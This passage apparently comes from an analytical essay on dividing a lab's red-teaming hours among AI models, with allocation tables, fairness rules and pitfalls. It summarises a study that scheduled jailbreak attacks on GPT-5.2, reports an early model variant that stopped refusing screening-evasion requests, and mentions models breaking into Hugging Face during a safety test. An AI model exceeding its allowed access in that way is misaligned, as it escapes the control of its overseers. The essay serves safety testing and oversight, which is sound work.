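| A | 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| B | 40 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| C | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| D | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Without any testing, the total risk is 160 points. The next table shows what 400 hours achieve under five rules, with hours rounded so that each row adds up to 400.

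| Rule | Hours on A, B, C, D | Residual risk of A, B, C, D | Total | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 246, 112, 42, 0 | 8.5, 4.3, 2.8, 10.0 | 25.6 | 10.0 |
| Utilitarian with a 20-hour floor | 235, 107, 38, 20 | 9.5, 4.8, 3.2, 9.0 | 26.5 | 9.5 |
| In proportion to baseline risk | 250, 100, 25, 25 | 8.2, 5.4, 4.7, 8.8 | 27.2 | 8.8 |
| Equal residual risk | 257, 82, 9, 52 | 7.7, 7.7, 7.7, 7.7 | 30.8 | 7.7 |
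| Equal hours | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 36.8, 5.4, 0.5, 6.1 | 48.8 | 36.8 |

The utilitarian rule and the rule of equal residual risk both give A more than 60 per cent of the hours, and their allocations to it differ by only 11 hours. The choice of rule affects roughly a sixth of the budget, mainly the hours for C and D, which start with the same risk. The utilitarian rule gives C 42 hours because testing works quickly there, and gives D none because its first hour is worth less than the last hour on any other model. The egalitarian rule gives C 9 hours, enough to bring it down to the common risk level, and gives D 52.

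An equal split is much worse than any of the others. Testers spend 100 hours on C, which has almost no risk left after the first 70 or so, while A still has more than a third of its original risk. Dividing the hours in proportion to baseline risk does surprisingly well and doesn't require response rates, so it would be a sensible starting point for a lab with no usable records.

The 20-hour floor adds less than 1 point to the total if the estimates are right. If D's baseline is really 100 instead of 10, the floor lowers the total by nearly 8 points. The floor therefore lowers the expected total if the chance of such an error is above about one in ten, even without counting anything testers learn in those 20 hours.

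Links between models can affect the split more than the floor does. Suppose 20 of A's 100 points come from suspicious requests that A hands to D, as Fable hands some to Opus. The baselines become 80 for A and 30 for D, and the utilitarian split changes to 200, 100, 34 and 66 hours for A, B, C and D. D goes from no hours to more than C gets, although the estimated danger of each request is unchanged.

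Whoever approves the split should see whole rows of a table like this one, including the totals. Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked people to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, and found that on average they spread it more evenly than was best. They suggest showing decision-makers complete allocations, each labelled with the overall risk it would leave, instead of asking them to compare options one at a time. In their experiment the chances of surviving the different catastrophes multiplied, which makes the best split harder to guess than when risks add up. But a manager who considers each model team's request separately could still easily end up with a split close to the bottom row.

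### When a response rate is wrong

A's response rate affects the result more than any other, because A has most of the risk. The next table shows the result if the true rate is half or double the estimate of 0.01.

| A's true response rate | Best utilitarian hours on A, B, C, D | Total residual risk | Total if the lab keeps its original split | Hours for equal residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
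| 0.005 | 278, 93, 29, 0 | 45.3 | 46.3 | 357, 43, 0, 0 |
| 0.01 | 246, 112, 42, 0 | 25.6 | 25.6 | 257, 82, 9, 52 |
| 0.02 | 187, 141, 62, 10 | 15.8 | 17.8 | 147, 102, 22, 129 |

If A responds half as fast as the lab believed and the lab keeps its original split, total risk is about 21 points higher than planned. The best possible split would have avoided only 1 of those points. At the utilitarian split, one more hour reduces total risk by the same amount on every model that gets any hours, so misplacing a few hours adds very little risk. A mistaken response rate is therefore a bigger problem for the lab's claims about how safe its models are than for its division of hours.

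The egalitarian split is much more sensitive. A's share ranges from 147 to 357 hours, because the rule has to bring A's risk down to the others' level however slowly it falls. If the lab keeps its original egalitarian split and A's true rate is 0.005, A ends up with 27.7 points of risk, compared with 16.8 under the split the rule would have chosen with the correct rate.

Some errors in the estimates hardly matter. If D's response rate is 0.01 instead of 0.005, the best utilitarian split gives D 10 hours instead of none, but total risk falls by less than a tenth of a point. Before paying for a better estimate, a lab should enter the top and bottom of the range in the spreadsheet and check whether the split changes enough to justify the expense.

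### Rules that switch at a set gap

A lab may want to level the risks of its models, but only up to a point. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, offer a rule for this, developed mainly for health care. The rule helps the worst-off until doing so takes too much from everyone else, then maximizes total utility. A single number, Δ, sets the gap at which it switches.

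Applied to the residual risks of two models, the rule minimizes a score:

2 · (larger residual risk) − Δ, if the two risks differ by no more than Δ

sum of the two residual risks, if they differ by more

The lab compares the best split that equalizes the two risks with the utilitarian split. It uses the equal-risk split if that adds less than Δ to the total risk, and otherwise uses the utilitarian one.

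Suppose a lab sets Δ at 10 points. In the earlier 200-hour example, with response rates of 0.04 and 0.01, levelling raised the total from 33.3 to 40.4. That increase of about 7 points is below Δ, so the lab levels. In the variant where testers could not reach 70 of B's 100 points, levelling raised the total from 83 to 149. That increase of about 66 points is above Δ, so the lab takes the utilitarian split. Both choices are reasonable, and the second avoids the waste that Arrow objected to.

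Alpha-fairness also lies between the two rules, but few people could say what an α of 1.5 means for their models, whereas Δ is in the same units as the risk. Hooker and Williams admit that choosing Δ is a judgement on which people will disagree. They propose calculating the allocations that several values of Δ would produce in typical cases and letting those affected choose. The organisation then has to agree only once, rather than for every budget. That would suit a lab whose model teams argue over hours each quarter and whose models serve different groups of people, so there is some reason to equalise risk across the models.

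An opposite rule maximizes the total benefit until inequality becomes too great, and only then prioritizes the worst-off. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field's methods, traces both rules to a proposal that Williams and Cookson made for two people in 2000. With Δ at 10, the opposite rule would divide the 200 hours into 52 for A and 148 for B, leaving risks of 12.7 and 22.7, which are 10 points apart. The total risk would be only 2 points higher than under the utilitarian split. But in the variant with the unreachable risk, the rule would give B 189 hours and leave a total risk of about 139 points. This version suits a lab only if it has already removed from the list any model that testing can't improve.

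With more than two models, the first rule can behave strangely. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) gives the general formula, in which u stands for each recipient's welfare and n for the number of recipients:

(n − 1)·Δ + sum over all recipients of max(u_i − Δ, u_min)

If welfare is the negative of residual risk, any model within Δ of the worst one counts as equally bad. Its risk can therefore rise to the worst model's level without making the split worse under the rule. In the four-model example with Δ at 1 point, the best split takes 16 hours from A, whose risk rises from 8.5 to 10, and gives them to B and C. D still gets nothing. With Δ at 3 points, the rule equalizes risk across all four models.

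Chen and Hooker identify this weakness in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*. They propose solving a series of optimization problems instead of one, helping the worst-off first, then the second worst-off, and so on. For a handful of models, a lab could get most of the benefit by checking whether the proposed split makes any model worse off without helping one that is even worse off.

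Hooker had earlier tried a simpler compromise, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the gap between the largest and smallest shares of the resource. Applied to testing, this would penalise unequal hours rather than unequal benefits, and so push the lab towards an equal split of hours, which did worst in the table.

### Moving hours as results come in

A lab can also allocate hours as results come in. It starts with a short trial on every model, then gives each new block of hours to the model where it looks most valuable. If returns diminish and the estimates of each block's value are accurate, this leads to the utilitarian split without long-range planning. In the four-model example, a lab working in 20-hour blocks would finish with 240, 120, 40 and 0 hours and 25.7 points of risk, compared with 25.6 for the exact solution.

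This method only requires the lab to know the value of the next block, which it can estimate much better than the baseline or the response rate. Holding back some hours gives part of the same advantage. Suppose the lab plans for 360 hours, then discovers that A's response rate is 0.005 and puts the last 40 hours into A. It ends with 45.5 points of risk instead of 46.3, which avoids about four fifths of the extra risk the wrong estimate would have caused. If the estimates turn out to be right, the lab uses the 40 hours as planned and loses only some time.

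A lab that always follows the latest results can be misled by bad luck. If testers find nothing on D in the trial, the lab never gives D another hour and never discovers its mistake. Thompson sampling, a standard method for such choices, reduces this risk. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option. Before each round, it draws one value at random from every range and picks the option with the highest value. A little-tried option has a wide range, so it sometimes gets picked. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the method settles on the option that works best.

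*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) tested this method on a related problem. Each harmful request allowed five tries from a fixed library of 30 known attacks, so the order of the attacks mattered. One approach ranked attacks by their past success. The others added an AI model's assessment of which attacks suited the request, Thompson sampling based on feedback from earlier requests, or both.

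On OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the approach that used everything cut the average number of tries per request from 2.60 to 2.40, and the text processed in the attacks by 31 per cent. When the researchers added a defence that changed which attacks worked, the average fell by more, from 3.39 to 2.71. The AI model that gave the opinions read nearly 12,000 tokens per request, several times what the attacks used, although about 90 per cent of that came from a cache. Thompson sampling did not use that model and cut attack text by the same 31 per cent, but it reduced tries only to 2.53. On the model that was easiest to break, using past success rates alone took only 1.14 tries per request, and the full approach did not lower that number.

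One difference between choosing models and choosing attacks is how much weight older results should get. An attack that worked yesterday will probably work today unless somebody has fixed the weakness, so it makes sense to count all past results equally, as the study did. But labs test models in order to fix their weaknesses. Engineers may already have fixed the ones found last month, so a lab should give those results less weight.

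Testers can drop an unpromising attack without harming anyone, but if they stop testing a model, its users remain exposed to any flaws the testers haven't found. Repeated failures suggest that an attack is poor, but they don't establish that a model is safe.

A lab also learns more slowly than a program that can try thousands of attacks and learn from each within seconds. If it assigns 400 hours in 20-hour blocks, it makes only 20 decisions, and it may wait weeks to learn whether a repair worked. Two unlucky random draws could misdirect a tenth of the budget. The lab should therefore start from its best estimates, keep the floor, and adjust the split gradually as results come in.

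### How the split goes wrong

Testers record findings, so the easiest mistake is to count findings as risk removed. One sign of this mistake is that the count keeps rising while new testers, starting afresh after the repairs, break the model as quickly as before. Another sign is a long list of unfinished repairs. In that case, the lab should move effort from finding weaknesses to fixing them before it changes the split between models.

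Another mistake is to rank models by how dangerous they are and fund them from the top down. Many organisations manage risks this way, scoring each one with a formula such as probability times impact and spending on the highest scores. Cox (2012), in *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets*, tested this practice on simulated risks and found that it could achieve as little as 60 per cent of the risk reduction that the best decisions would provide for the same cost. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98 to 100 per cent, except with the smallest budgets, which covered very few risks.

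The four-model example gives a similar result. A lab that puts all 400 hours into A, because A has the highest score, removes 98 points of risk, 73 per cent of the 134 that the utilitarian split removes. If it instead recalculates the scores after every hour and always works on the model with the most risk left, it removes 129 points. This procedure is the egalitarian rule. To follow the utilitarian rule, the lab would have to multiply each model's score by its response rate.

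This mistake is visible when a lab's planning documents contain a score for every model but no estimate of what an hour would achieve. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes a similar case at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which compared the sizes of environmental threats with the staff and money it devoted to each. The agency found that its resources did not go primarily to the risks its staff considered largest. That may have been a fault, but the comparison can't establish it, because the agency may have been able to do little about some of the largest risks.

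Even a list ranked by risk reduction per hour can mislead when projects depend on the same assumption. Suppose two projects each remove 6 points if a new interpretability tool works and nothing if it fails, with even odds. A third project, which doesn't depend on the tool, has an even chance of removing 5 points or nothing. A lab with time for two projects that follows the ranking will choose the first two. They remove 6 points on average, but half the time they remove nothing. Replacing one of them with the third project lowers the average to 5.5 points and cuts the chance of removing nothing to one in four. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, argues for choosing whole portfolios for this reason. A lab that cares only about the average should still choose the first two projects, but one that especially wants to avoid removing nothing should replace one of them with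 the third.

A plan that gives a model 112 hours is falsely precise if nobody can say what would change the figure. In the sensitivity test, B's share ranged from 93 to 141 hours depending on A's response rate, so the plan should list it as "roughly 90 to 140". If changing an estimate within its range reverses which of two models gets more hours, the lab doesn't know which should get more and can reasonably split the difference.

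Labs can also mistakenly abandon a model after a clean result. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that D's baseline is 100 and an 80 per cent chance that it is 10, which gives an average of 28. A clean test that halves the odds of the higher baseline lowers its probability to 11 per cent and the average to 20. The next hour on D is then worth 0.10 points, still more than the 0.085 points that another hour on any of the other three models is worth under the utilitarian split. A sign of this mistake is that a model's hours drop to zero right after a good report, with no new estimate of its risk on file.

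A clean result also goes out of date. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused requests for help in evading screening even with the external classifiers switched off, but an early variant of the new model rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the loss of one layer of protection. A lab should therefore record which layers each test covered and give each clean result an expiry condition, such as any new training or any change to the safeguards.

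### When the launch date decides

A lab can end up dividing hours by its launch calendar instead of by these calculations. Suppose C, one of the two least dangerous models in the example, is about to launch, and the lab gives it 200 of the 400 hours. Even if the lab divides the other 200 in the best way, total risk is 46.7 points, almost as bad as with equal hours. A repair made before release protects people from the first day, which justifies doing C's 42 hours early but not raising them to 200. A lab can spot this problem in a chart of hours by week if every peak falls just before a launch and older models get almost nothing between peaks.

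Launch schedules also limit how much testing can be done. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that some outside testers were getting days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers often shared a single connection and quickly reached its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testing periods are short because evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies, which grant access voluntarily.

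Published dates show that outside evaluators may have only days to test a model. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists 8 days for AISI with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 3 working days with Opus 4.6 the following February. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. The list can't establish a trend, because it includes only tests whose length somebody disclosed, and an AI model compiled it with human spot checks. SecureBio had nearly three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra from first access to final report, but it received the updated launch candidates only in the last week.

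A short window changes which work is worth doing. In three days, testers can run attacks they already have, but they can't learn an unfamiliar safeguard or build an interpretability tool. A lab that measures response rates only in such windows will underestimate what experts could achieve with more time, and may then cut their hours further.

One remedy is to fix the testing period in advance. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers use a substantially more capable model internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, with exceptions for emergencies. This would stop a deadline from shortening the testing period, but a lab could still have hardly anyone test the model, so the rule would also need a minimum number of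 testing hours.

Another option is to separate testing from launches altogether. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught failures such as the July incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. That failure arose much earlier in development. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, evaluation and internal use. People who are present throughout can move to whichever model looks most worrying that week, unlike a team with three days' access to one model.
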